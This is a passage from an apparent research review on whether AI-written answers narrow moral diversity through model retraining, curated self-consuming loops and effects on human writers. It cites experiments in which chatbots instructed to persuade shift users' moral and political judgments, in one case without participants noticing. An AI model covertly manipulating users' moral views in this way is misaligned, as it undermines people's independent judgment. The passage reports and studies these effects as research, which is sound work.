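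They also checked whether the chat model had lost anything worthwhile. They compared each chat answer with five base answers, using GPT-4 to rate how much of each base answer's content the chat answer contained and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and some were junk, such as a stray block of computer code. The researchers concluded that post-training had removed mostly poor material and gathered the useful points into one longer text.

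This is good news for a single reader and supports those who favor range answers, but it is less reassuring for the moral corpus. The chat model's five answers would add five similar texts to a later training set, while the base model's would add five different ones, though many would be poor. The test could also have missed the loss of an unusual view, because losing a view that GPT-4 rated unhelpful would have counted as only a small loss.

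The study has other limits. "Both" covers only two sides, and few of the questions were moral. It used English questions and older models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Lake and colleagues warn that larger models might behave differently. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives one reason to expect exceptions. It reports that fine-tuning consistently made outputs more concentrated by two measures, but a third measure fell clearly only on structured tasks such as math and coding, and could rise on others.

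### Comparing model texts with human texts

Moving variety into single answers would do less harm if a large set of model answers still covered as wide a range as a set of human texts. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, from August 2026, tested whether it does on three creative tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, naming ten words as different from each other as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

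The researchers split the human texts for each task into two equal samples. A program converted every text into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A text in the first human sample counted as covered if at least one model text fell within a set distance of it. The second human sample, the same size as the model's, provided a baseline for how much coverage to expect from people. The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at a low and a high sampling temperature.

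| Task | Texts per sample | Models, low temperature | Models, high temperature | Models, average | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 2,000 | 0.208 | 0.495 | 0.352 | 0.889 |
| Ten different words | 500 | 0.220 | 0.552 | 0.386 | 0.894 |
| Fan fiction | 2,000 | 0.399 | 0.534 | 0.467 | 0.885 |

Between 94 and 98 percent of the models' texts fell within the range of the human ones, compared with 90 to 93 percent of the texts in the second human sample. The models' texts stayed near the center of that range and missed many of the less typical human responses. For the 30 percent of human responses furthest from the center, the best model setting on each task achieved 24 to 41 percent of the human sample's coverage, compared with 62 to 75 percent overall. In the fan fiction, the human passages that the best setting missed were about twice as likely to include characters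 from outside the Harry Potter books.

The researchers pooled texts from all ten combinations of model and temperature, which gave them ten times as many texts as the human sample. Coverage still reached only 79 to 89 percent of the human level.

The study also provides a real example of the problem in the worked example, where a set of texts can be varied but not in the ways that human writing is. Across the ten combinations, fan fiction with more internal variety did not reliably cover more of the human writing (a correlation of 0.35), though ten points are too few for a precise estimate.

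The rope task is relevant to range answers because its prompt asked for a numbered list of distinct uses, and the researchers counted each item separately. Even with the list format, coverage was not close to the human level. Items within a list differed, but similar ideas recurred across lists.

None of the tasks involved moral questions, and nobody knows whether views on eating meat have a center and edges in the same sense. The fan fiction comparison is also uneven, since the models wrote complete short stories on request while the human texts were excerpts of work written for other fans. If the pattern did carry over, models would miss texts like view D. A study of moral writing would first need to split each range answer into its separate views, because the program would otherwise turn a four-view answer into one point and lose the variety within it.

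### What a model would learn from lists

The best available guide to what a model would learn from a collection of range answers is a general result about training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. That probability is 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.05², or about 0.44, for the views defended in the human essays on meat, and 1 for identical lists.

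A model's collision probability, the chance that two independent samples match, provably can't differ from its training source's by more than √KL, where KL measures how far the model's distribution is from the source's. So as the model learns the source more accurately, its variety must approach the source's, whether that is high or low.

The researchers tested the idea on four small models and three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on enough survey responses, all four came close to the human rate on every survey. On programming problems, some models began with too much variety and others with too little, and training moved both toward the human level.

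If the same holds for moral writing, a model trained on varied essays should produce varied essays, and a model trained on thousands of near-identical lists should produce that list. It could not learn from the lists that 60 percent of people hold A and 10 percent hold C unless they included those figures. A model trained on single verdicts would learn even less about how common each view is. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) found that models trained on the share of people who gave each survey answer predicted public opinion much better than models trained only on the most common answer.

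However, after Ziaei trained her models on real survey responses, their answers became less spread out than people's. Her results may differ from those of Skobelev and colleagues partly because her measure compares predictions across many respondents, while theirs compares repeated answers to one prompt. Varied training data may therefore be necessary for varied output but not sufficient.

The theorem also doesn't cover requests unlike those in the training data. A model that has learned to answer moral questions with a list might still write a good essay for view C when asked, drawing on older texts from pre-training, or it might just pad out the list entry. Such abilities can fade, as Dierking and colleagues found with models trained on one side of a disagreement, but a list at least still mentions the other views.

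No published experiment seems to settle the matter. Fu and colleagues trained models on list-style answers, but they scored how many perspectives the models listed, which is a different question. A direct test would train copies of one base model on equal amounts of single verdicts, range answers and matched essays about the same moral questions. Researchers would then ask each copy for its answer and for an essay defending each view, and train the next round on the results. They would need to record which views survive, how common each one is, and whether people who hold a view recognize the argument for it as their own.

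## How selecting outputs changes diversity over repeated retraining

In the calculation on meat essays, every text an assistant writes goes into the next training set. In practice, people discard much of what a model produces. Users ask for several drafts and publish one, readers share some posts and ignore others, annotators choose between answers, and developers filter the data they collect. This selection can undo the effect of an assistant's design. If an assistant's essays match the population's mix of views exactly but its users post only the essays for view A, the next model will learn only view A.

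Selection can make a rare view common if the people selecting outputs like it, whereas sharpening and chance loss mostly make rare views appear less often.

### Selection by one reward function

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, start from a familiar case. Someone types a prompt into the image generator Midjourney, gets four pictures, and asks for a larger version of the best one. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures, so a developer who trains on it learns from the winners. The researchers describe each round of such a loop in three steps:

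- The current model produces K candidates.
- A selector picks one. Each candidate x has a score r(x), its reward, and the selector picks it with probability e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r for all K candidates. This is the Bradley-Terry rule, extended to more than two options.
- The next model learns the distribution of the picks exactly.

Under this rule, a candidate that scores 1 point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to win. When K is large, each round changes the share p(x) of every output in a simple way:

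p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / Z

Z is the average of e^r over everything the current model writes, so outputs whose e^r is above this average become more common and the rest become rarer. Over t rounds, the rule multiplies an output's original share by e^(t·r(x)), before rescaling. Ferbach and colleagues show that this matches preference training in which the penalty for drifting from the original model has a weight of 1/t. Ten rounds of selecting preferred outputs therefore change the model as much as preference training with a penalty weight of 0.1, even though the model never receives the scores.

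Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward keeps rising until every remaining output has the highest reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other, and all other outputs disappear.

Suppose selectors score essays for view C 0.2 points higher than other essays on meat, so they choose C over a rival 55 percent of the time. C's share of the essays grows from 10 percent to 45 percent after ten rounds, 86 percent after twenty and 98 percent after thirty. View A starts out six times as common as C, but this only delays C's rise.

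New human writing limits the damage. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if each round includes a fixed share of real data, the model stays within a bounded distance of the original distribution, although its average reward still rises above the starting level. If half the essays in every round came from people, in the original proportions, C would settle at about 12 percent. But if selectors gave C a score 2 points higher, it would settle at about 49 percent. Human text therefore limits the effect of a mild preference much better than that of a strong one. It may also fail to protect against sabotage, since *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model when attackers corrupted the selections.

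These results assume that the selectors' tastes never change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the selectors' preferences drift toward whatever the model currently produces. Without outside data, almost any output can then become the only one the model produces if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's writing and the selectors' tastes, which they call "winner lock-in". With enough outside data in each round, the system instead reaches the same balance from any starting point. They cite evidence that AI text changes people's opinions, but their theory assumes the drift and gives all selectors the same preferences.

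### Picking the reward at random

A single reward function represents one group's preferences. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when two groups take part. They changed one step of the loop so that each pick uses the first group's reward function, r₁, with probability q and the second group's, r₂, with probability 1 − q. The weight q could be the first group's share of the selectors, or how much influence a developer decides to give that group.

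The picks are now a mixture of what the two groups choose, so with many candidates the update becomes:

p_next(x) = p(x) · [ q · e^r₁(x) / Z₁ + (1 − q) · e^r₂(x) / Z₂ ]

Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂ over the model's current output. Dividing each group's scores by its own average protects the smaller group. Suppose the first group likes essays for view A and makes 70 percent of the picks, while the second likes essays for view C and makes 30 percent. If C has fallen to 5 percent of the model's output, a large set of candidates still includes a few C essays, and the second group picks one nearly every time. C therefore makes up about 30 percent of the next training set. Each of a group's picks increases the share of its favorites more as those favorites become rarer.

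Averaging the groups' scores instead would make everyone select by one reward function. If each group scores its own favorites 3 points above the other's, A's weighted average would be 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2 points higher than C's, and C would disappear.

### How far the shares can drift

A group's picks sometimes land on the other group's favorites, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. To measure it, they count an output as a group's favorite if it scores within a small tolerance ε of that group's top score. They then take the reward gap Δ, which is roughly how far the other group's favorites fall short of that top score. Allowing for the tolerance on both sides, the leakage factor is:

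κ = e^−(Δ − 2ε)

A group's gap is an upper limit on how strongly its selection can boost one of the other group's favorites relative to one of its own. The two groups can have different gaps, but the formulas are shorter if the gaps are equal.

The analysis assumes that the two sets of favorites do not overlap, that the first model produces some of each, and that all other outputs lose ground every round. Eventually only favorites remain. Let a be the share that belongs to the first group. The limits on a follow in three steps:

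- When the first group picks, it chooses one of its own favorites with probability at least a / (a + κ(1 − a)).
- It makes a fraction q of the picks, so the next round's share is at least q · a / (a + κ(1 − a)).
- Once the share has settled, this minimum cannot exceed a itself, so a + κ(1 − a) must be at least q.

Rearranging the last line gives the lower limit, and the same argument for the second group gives the upper one:

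(q − κ) / (1 − κ) ≤ a ≤ q / (1 − κ)

With q = 0.7, a tolerance of 0.1 and a gap of 3, κ is e^−2.8, or about 0.061, and the first group's share must settle between about 0.68 and 0.75. With a gap of 1, κ is about 0.449, and the limits are 0.46 and 1.27. Since a share can't exceed 1, the upper limit has no effect, and there is no guarantee that the second group's favorites survive.

Diversity may still survive without a guarantee. In the simplest case, where each group scores all its own favorites equally and all the other group's favorites Δ lower, the update has an exact solution. With κ = e^−Δ, the final share is (q − κ(1 − q)) / (1 − κ), or 1 if that value exceeds 1.

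| Reward gap | How often a group member picks their own favorite over the other group's | Limits on the first group's share (q = 0.7, tolerance 0.1) | Exact share in the simplest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.68 to 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 to 1 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0 to 1 | 1 |

At a gap of 1, the smaller group's favorites survive, but they make up only 7 percent of the writing even though the group makes 30 percent of the picks. At a gap of 0.5, its favorites disappear. The exact solution shows that, for its favorites to survive, the smaller group must choose them in a share of head-to-head choices that exceeds the larger group's share of the picks. If the larger group makes 70 percent of the picks, the smaller group must choose its own favorites more than 70 percent of the time.

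This rule is hard for small minorities to meet. If the 5 percent who hold view D made 5 percent of the picks, they would have to choose essays for D over the alternative more than 95 percent of the time for those essays to survive. People who have arranged their lives around a moral view may well do that, but a small group with a mild preference would lose its essays entirely.

### A bargain between the groups

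Falahati and colleagues also interpret the final mixture as a fair compromise, using John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. This solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. Here, a group's no-deal result is the average score it would give if the model wrote only the other group's favorites.

If a share α of the writing consists of the first group's favorites, the first group's gain is proportional to α and the second's to 1 − α. The weighted product of the gains is therefore proportional to α^q · (1 − α)^(1−q), which is highest at α = q. With q = 0.7, this expression is 0.54 at a 70–30 split, 0.50 at an even split, and zero if either group gets everything. If both groups stood to gain equally, maximizing their weighted total gain instead would give everything to the larger group.

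The outcome matches Nash's solution exactly only when leakage is negligible. Whether the bargain is fair also depends on q, which someone chooses before the process starts. If 95 percent of the annotators come from one country, their shared favorites make up about 95 percent of the writing, and this counts as fair under the formula.

### What the experiments found

In the simplest experiment, Falahati and colleagues placed two targets on a plane, rewarded points near one or the other, and retrained a simple statistical model for 50 rounds. Selecting by one reward drew all the points to one target, while alternating between the two rewards kept a cluster at each. When the targets were less than about 2 units apart, the clusters merged somewhere between them, because a point in the middle scored well on both rewards. The setup made it easier to keep two clusters, since the researchers let the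 model form only one cluster in the first ten rounds and two after that.

Their main image test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes. Each preference rewarded images that a classifier assigned to one class. In each of 25 rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500. They measured how evenly the results were spread over the classes using entropy, which is 0 if all the results are in one class, 0.69 if they are split equally between two, and 2.30 if they are split equally among all ten.

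| Share of picks for the less influential of two preferences | Entropy after retraining |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.098 |
| 40% | 0.791 |
| 30% | 0.036 |
| 20% | 0.113 |
| 10% | 0.010 |
| 0% | 0.032 |

The result at 30 percent is much less diverse than the theory suggests. If leakage between the classes were negligible, the model would settle at a 70–30 mixture with an entropy of about 0.61. The actual entropy of 0.036 means that one class made up more than 99 percent of the images, even though the minority preference had 30 percent of the picks. Leakage may be responsible, or the image model may not have learned the selected distribution as exactly as the theory assumes.

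Adding more equally weighted preferences raised entropy to 1.357 with three, 1.670 with four and 1.687 with five, and also improved image quality. In another test, the researchers replaced the class rewards with three programs that predict which pictures people like. Scores on a given program stayed varied mainly when that program was used for selection. When two of the programs were used, scores on the third became about as uniform as under a single reward. By analogy, a large and varied group of selectors might do little to preserve view D if none of them valued it.

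In a text experiment, Falahati and colleagues retrained a small GPT-2 model for 20 rounds using two preferences, each rewarding outputs close to a different target word count. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the output lengths remained, so the model did not converge on a single length between them.

An experiment in the appendix is closer to how developers train assistants. The researchers retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on its own answers for 30 rounds, using one program to score helpfulness and another to score safety. Selecting answers by only one score lowered the other. Using each score half the time kept both competitive and the wording more varied, with about 60 percent of word pairs distinct, compared with 47 to 49 percent when only one score was used.

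None of these experiments used moral text. Counting distinct word pairs measures variety of phrasing, and a model could defend a single moral view in many different phrasings. Also, one answer can be both helpful and safe, but an essay can't argue both that eating meat is fine and that it is always wrong.

### Small pools and compromise answers

The theory assumes that selectors choose from many candidates. In one of the simulations by Falahati and colleagues, the results were almost the same for any pool of 256 or more candidates. But Midjourney users choose from four pictures, and annotators often compare two answers. Ferbach and colleagues show that with K candidates, an output's share can grow at most K-fold in a round. People who like a rare view can't select it if none of their candidates express it.

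The next table shows how much this matters by giving the smaller group's final share of the writing. The figures are illustrative calculations for a case with two groups, where everyone picks one of their own group's favorites whenever the pool contains one.

| Candidates per pick | Group that makes 30% of picks | Group that makes 5% of picks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 12% | 0% |
| 30 | 30% | 3% |
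| 100 | 30% | 5% |

With only two candidates, pluralistic selection works like repeated majority voting. Any view whose supporters make less than half the picks eventually disappears, however strongly they prefer it.

Large pools have a different problem, which particularly affects range answers. The theory requires that texts that are nobody's favorite become less common, but Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that a compromise several groups like can break this condition. A range answer could be such a compromise. Suppose the four groups in the meat example make 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent of the picks, and each strongly prefers essays for its own view to essays for the others but scores a range answer only 1 point below its own essays. Over many rounds, the collection settles at about 57 percent range answers, 39 percent essays for A and 4 percent essays for B. Essays for C and D disappear,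 leaving those views only in the range answers. If each group scored range answers 2 points lower instead, the range answers would disappear and the essays would stay close to their original proportions.

A small difference in how much people like answers that present a range of views could determine whether moral variety ends up within individual documents or between them, however the assistant was originally designed.

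### When a text has to pass two filters

Falahati and colleagues' random choice of reward lets a text survive if either group picks it. In another paper, *The Alignment Game* (2026), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues studied what happens when a text must satisfy two groups in turn. The first is the owner, meaning the company that develops the model, and the second is the public. The owner selects from the current model's output and trains the next model on its picks. The public then selects from the new model's output by sharing and upvoting, and its picks are added to the data for the next round.

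They proved that the outcome depends on how far the two agree:

- **Same favorites.** The model converges on those favorites, and everything else disappears exponentially fast.
- **Some shared favorites.** Only the shared ones survive. Anything that just the owner or just the public loves disappears.
- **No shared favorites.** The owner's favorites survive, and among those, the ones the public likes best.

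A mixture of selectors preserves variety because picking a group at random adds the groups' effects, so a high score from either group is enough to keep an output. Two filters in sequence reduce variety because they multiply those effects. Since e^r₁ · e^r₂ = e^(r₁ + r₂), the filters act like a single reward function equal to the sum of the scores, which brings back the collapse that Ferbach and colleagues described.

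Suppose the owner prefers essays for A, the public prefers essays for C, and each scores the other's favorites 3 points below their own. Both score essays for B, the view that objects only to factory farming, 1 point below their favorites. If the owner and the public are equally likely to do the picking and the pool is large, B dies out while A and C survive. If every essay must instead pass both filters, B loses 2 points in total and A and C lose 3 each, so B's odds against each rival grow 2.7-fold every round. If B started with 1 percent of the essays, it would have more than 99 percent after ten rounds.

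*The Alignment Game* says that when the owner and the public share no favorites, the owner prevails because it acts first. But in the large-pool arithmetic, the two filters are multiplied together, so their order makes no difference. The owner's advantage seems to come instead from its picks training the next model directly, while the public's picks only join the pool of data. The supporting text experiment, which used preferences about length, is also hard to interpret. When the two sides disagreed completely, the outputs settled at around four words. The paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so the result is either a compromise or a win for the owner, depending on which range is correct.

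The paper's best-known result is an impossibility theorem. It says that when the owner's and the public's favorites differ, the process can't have all three of these properties:

- **Full coverage:** some of what only the owner loves and some of what only the public loves both survive.
- **Symmetric influence:** swapping the two sides' preferences would not change the outcome.
- **Independence from the start:** the outcome doesn't depend on what the first model happened to write.

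A designer has to give up at least one of full coverage, symmetric influence, and independence. Losing full coverage makes the writing uniform, losing symmetric influence gives one side more power, and losing independence makes the first model's accidental traits permanent.

The paper states the theorem for any repeated selection that uses the Bradley-Terry rule, which seems too broad. In the simplest case of random selection, two equally weighted groups with one favorite apiece each end up with half the writing, from any starting mixture that contains both favorites, and this outcome satisfies all three conditions. The theorem is therefore better understood as a limit on filtering in sequence. In the master's thesis *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, which combines the two analyses, Falahati (2026) likewise concludes that the result depends on how the process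 combines preferences as well as on which preferences it includes.

### Which process preference training resembles

Standard preference training is closest to selection by a single reward function, because it fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons even when the annotators disagree. If 70 percent of annotators always prefer essays for A and 30 percent always prefer essays for C, the best-fitting reward scores A higher than C by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Each round of selection from a large pool with that reward multiplies A's odds by 7/3. If A and C each start with half the essays, A will have almost 99 percent after five rounds. Repeated selection gradually removes the minority's view, even though the reward model accurately represents the disagreement as a modest difference in scores.

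Developers can also process the ratings before training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways to do this. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs, and their scores differed in 85 percent of cases. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic each became.

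| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only pairs on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring raters to agree. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement among raters contains useful information, as Sorensen and colleagues had argued.

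Of these methods, requiring all raters to agree is the most like making a text pass every filter, and it performed worst. This may be partly because raters agreed on only about 15 percent of the pairs, which left much less data. But the amount of data can't explain all the differences between methods, because averaging worked much better than majority voting, although both left one rating per pair.

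The study measured toxicity after a single round of training, so it doesn't show which method preserves moral variety. A model can become less toxic while its range of views shrinks. Keeping every rating also differs from choosing a group at random for each pick, because the ratings still train one model toward one set of preferences. The minority's ratings moderate the majority's but don't guarantee the minority's favorites a share of the output.

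Ali and colleagues also found that the choice of raters affects the result. Models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the same scale. In Falahati and colleagues' terms, the people who recruit the raters set q.

Falahati and colleagues compare their random choice of reward to training assistants for several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which they note developers apply either in sequence or at random. By the reasoning of *The Alignment Game*, this difference matters because an answer has to meet every goal when they are applied in sequence, such as first passing a safety filter and then pleasing annotators.

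Selection on the public web is closer to random, because a text can survive there if any one community likes it enough to share it. A vegan forum may keep essays for view D that most other readers would ignore. But the forum's members can only choose AI-written essays from what the assistant produces. If the developer's training has already removed essays for D from its output, members will have to write their own.

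## Whether people who read several views go on to write their own

A vegan who finds no AI-written essays for view D can still write their own. The arithmetic on retraining assumed that people would keep writing as they had before, so new human essays stopped the shares from drifting. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, question that assumption. They distinguish model collapse, in which models degrade by training on AI output, from an earlier loop in which AI influences people before they write. Developers can keep a training set clean by preserving old text, filtering out AI text and commissioning new human writing, but these measures can't restore the independence of writers whom AI has already influenced.

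The argument is weaker for text written before AI assistants existed, because they could not have influenced it. But that text is getting older, and a developer who relied on it would risk preserving the norms of its time.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's main concern is "AI delegation", which means basing an important decision on an AI's recommendation or framing without much checking, comparison or thought. They concede that nobody knows how common delegation is, because most studies measure willingness or self-reported use. In the most complete form they describe, the system gives "an answer, not a range of considered options". An answer that presents several views might therefore make delegation less likely, because the reader sees the alternatives.

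### Whether several views move readers less than one

A single verdict from an AI can change people's moral judgments. Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that people tended to follow ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated its influence. In a later experiment, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT advised people against sacrificing one life to save five, and the advice influenced their judgments whether or not it included an argument. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), however, reports that AI recommendations with reasons produced about as much conformity as a human majority did, while those without reasons had no significant effect. An answer that presents several views without a verdict should influence readers less if the verdict itself is what moves them, but if the reasons move them, it pushes them in several directions at once.

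In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot told to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot made their ratings stricter or more lenient, as instructed, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The control chatbot didn't change their ratings. Participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them and found both chatbots equally convincing. The sample is small, though, and a chatbot told to persuade is more forceful than an assistant that just gives its verdict.

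The closest comparisons between one-sided and neutral answers come from politics. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. Models told to argue one side shifted attitudes by over 10 percentage points more than models without that instruction. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the results ruled out any effect as large as the minimum the researchers had preregistered as meaningful. An uninstructed model doesn't necessarily present several views, but the result suggests that ordinary conversation persuades much less than advocacy.

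A model that its developers consider neutral can still move readers' views in one direction. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), biased models moved people toward the bias, even against their party's usual position. But on topics that liberals tend to support, the neutral model also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, so far that the liberal-biased model had no further effect.

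In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated a chatbot changed their opinions by 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than people who read fixed statements, a difference that was not significant. But the average gap between the person's and the chatbot's positions fell from 3.5 to 1.7 points, mostly because the chatbot's position shifted toward the person's.

On average, readers' opinions probably shift less after a neutral answer than after a one-sided one. But opinions can become less diverse even when the average doesn't change. Suppose half of a group rates eating meat at 2 on a seven-point scale of wrongness and half rates it at 6. If everyone reads a balanced answer and moves one point toward the middle, the average stays at 4 while the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, so an experiment that reported only the average would find no effect.

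Readers' approval matters too, because it affects which answers people keep and share. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had liberals and conservatives rate AI answers on 20 political issues. On 85 percent of the issues, any answer that one side rated higher than the balanced one was rated lower by the other side. Each side still rated the balanced answer somewhat lower than an answer that argued its own case. Repeated choices about what to keep and share can favor a widely liked compromise like this over essays that argue for a single view.

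### From opinions to writing

All these experiments measured opinions or approval, and a change in opinion may not affect what people write. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out that effects on attitudes and on behavior don't always match. In its experiments with 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI had sizable effects on political actions, including signing real petitions. But signing a petition takes much less effort than writing an essay, and the AI argued for only one side.

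Most of the studies that looked at writing examined what people wrote with an assistant's help. In a trial reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 people were asked to write essays on whether money leads to happiness. Heavy reliance on a model raised the share of neutral essays by 68.9 percent compared with having no model. A neutral essay may contain more views than a one-sided one, but a collection of neutral essays varies less from essay to essay.

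*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing one voice with several. About 250 people wrote essays with no assistant, one general assistant or two assistants with different roles. Ideas were slightly more alike across the essays written with one assistant than across the unaided ones (average similarity 0.748 compared with 0.735). Similarity did not rise significantly with two assistants. However, the two assistants did not represent opposing moral views.

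A separate math experiment in the same paper tested people after the help had ended, which the writing experiment did not do. People who had worked with a tutor and two simulated classmates who made mistakes got about 65 percent of the answers right, compared with 59 percent for those with only the tutor and 42 percent for those with no help. The difference between 65 and 59 percent was not significant, so the classmates may have added nothing.

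In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025), people reading research papers wrote answers to questions and then revised them, either alone or with one or several AI discussants. Those with a discussant expressed on average about 0.4 to 0.5 more distinct viewpoints per answer than those without. Several discussants did not do significantly better than one, so the number of discussants may have mattered little.

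In another experiment, people watched AI-generated Japanese rap battles that argued both sides of social issues. According to *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026), viewers listed 254 opinions and discussion points beforehand and 247 new ones afterward. Viewers who knew least about an issue gained the most, ending with 3.32 times as many as they started with. These figures only compare viewers before and after watching, so they don't show whether a one-sided performance would have worked as well. They also don't measure how much viewers' lists differed from one another. If every viewer learned the same three points, each list would grow while the lists became more alike.

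There seems to be no experiment in which some people read a single verdict, others read an answer that gives several views, and both groups later write about the question without help. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) reviews the nearest evidence, a finding that people who had written with a biased model afterward gave survey answers that leaned toward its bias. This suggests that the influence outlasts the writing session, but the finding concerns survey answers rather than essays, and the model had only one bias.

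### How a loop through people could fix opinion in place

Without such an experiment, the best account of the long run is the mathematical model by Qiu and colleagues, in which an AI adviser and its users mistake each other's estimates for independent evidence. The threshold for settling on a false answer comes from the way confidence builds up. In each round, every user gathers some private evidence and combines it with the adviser's latest estimate, giving more weight to whichever comes with more confidence. The feedback has two steps:

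- The adviser adds up the confidence of all N − 1 users, multiplied by its trust in them, λ₁. This trust represents how strongly developers train on users' preferences.
- Each user adds the adviser's confidence to their own, multiplied by their trust in the adviser, λ₂.

Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies the confidence that participants borrow from each other by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is greater than 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while private evidence accumulates at a steady rate. New evidence soon carries almost no weight, and the group keeps whatever error it started with. In simulations, groups reached the truth when the factor was 0.9 but settled on a false value every time when it was 1.1. A larger group doesn't automatically cross the threshold, because people may trust each report less when it summarizes more people's views.

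Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with written opinions. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, along with an authority who consulted those opinions and advised each person. The opinions converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the group began divided on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring, and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

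The simulation's instructions made convergence more likely. The authority had to "choose one belief" and state it in under ten words, and the simulated people had to take a clear position without calling the issue complex. In both the mathematical model and the simulation, the authority broadcasts one combined belief. The paper's main text includes no simulation in which it broadcasts the spread of opinion instead.

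As a rough calculation, suppose 100 users' estimates have a standard deviation of 10. An adviser that pools them as independent evidence will report the average with a margin of error of 1, while one that describes the spread will report that individual estimates typically differ from the average by about 10. If users treat these figures as the uncertainty of each report, they will give the second report a hundredth of the weight they give the first. This roughly cancels the N − 1 in the formula and leaves a factor of λ₁λ₂, which is 0.01 when both levels of trust are 0.1.

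The protection can be lost if users start moving toward the reported average, because the spread then narrows and the next report makes the group look more certain than its private evidence justifies. A moral question may also have no meaningful average. A user who learns that people divide 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent on eating meat can treat the figures as a description and keep their own view, or treat popularity as evidence and move toward the majority view. An answer that lists a range of views without percentages gives users no majority to follow, though they may still assume that any view on the list is respectable.

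Lower trust would also weaken the loop. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 people in which a strong warning that a model was politically biased made it 28 percent less persuasive. If trust were 0.11 on both sides and N were 101, the factor would be 1.21, and cutting users' trust by 28 percent would lower it to 0.87. These figures are only illustrative, because persuasion and trust in this sense are different quantities. The warning also did some harm, because the model was correcting misconceptions and the share of people who completely reversed a mistaken view fell from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

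Qiu and colleagues found the drops in diversity among real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a new version. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of diversity trended downward after version changes, but the trend was significant for only two.

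Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, because other changes at the same time could have affected the trend. Their measure also records which concepts people raised, not which side they took, so users could discuss fewer moral topics while disagreeing about them as much as before.

### When writers settle for the default

Moral writing could also become more uniform without anyone changing their mind. In the economic model by Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, people keep their views but don't always take the trouble to express them. Each person has a preferred position on a scale, such as how strict an essay on eating meat should be. The assistant's default text sits at the population's average. A user who works with the assistant chooses how much to explain, so as to minimize the expected value of:

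(text's position − preferred position)² + c × information shared

Here c is the cost of communicating with the assistant. The user can also write alone, which produces exactly the text they want at a fixed cost in effort. This divides people into three groups:

- People with common views accept the default.
- People with less common views explain what they want and get a text somewhere between their view and the average.
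- People with the most unusual views write alone, because explaining would take more effort than writing.

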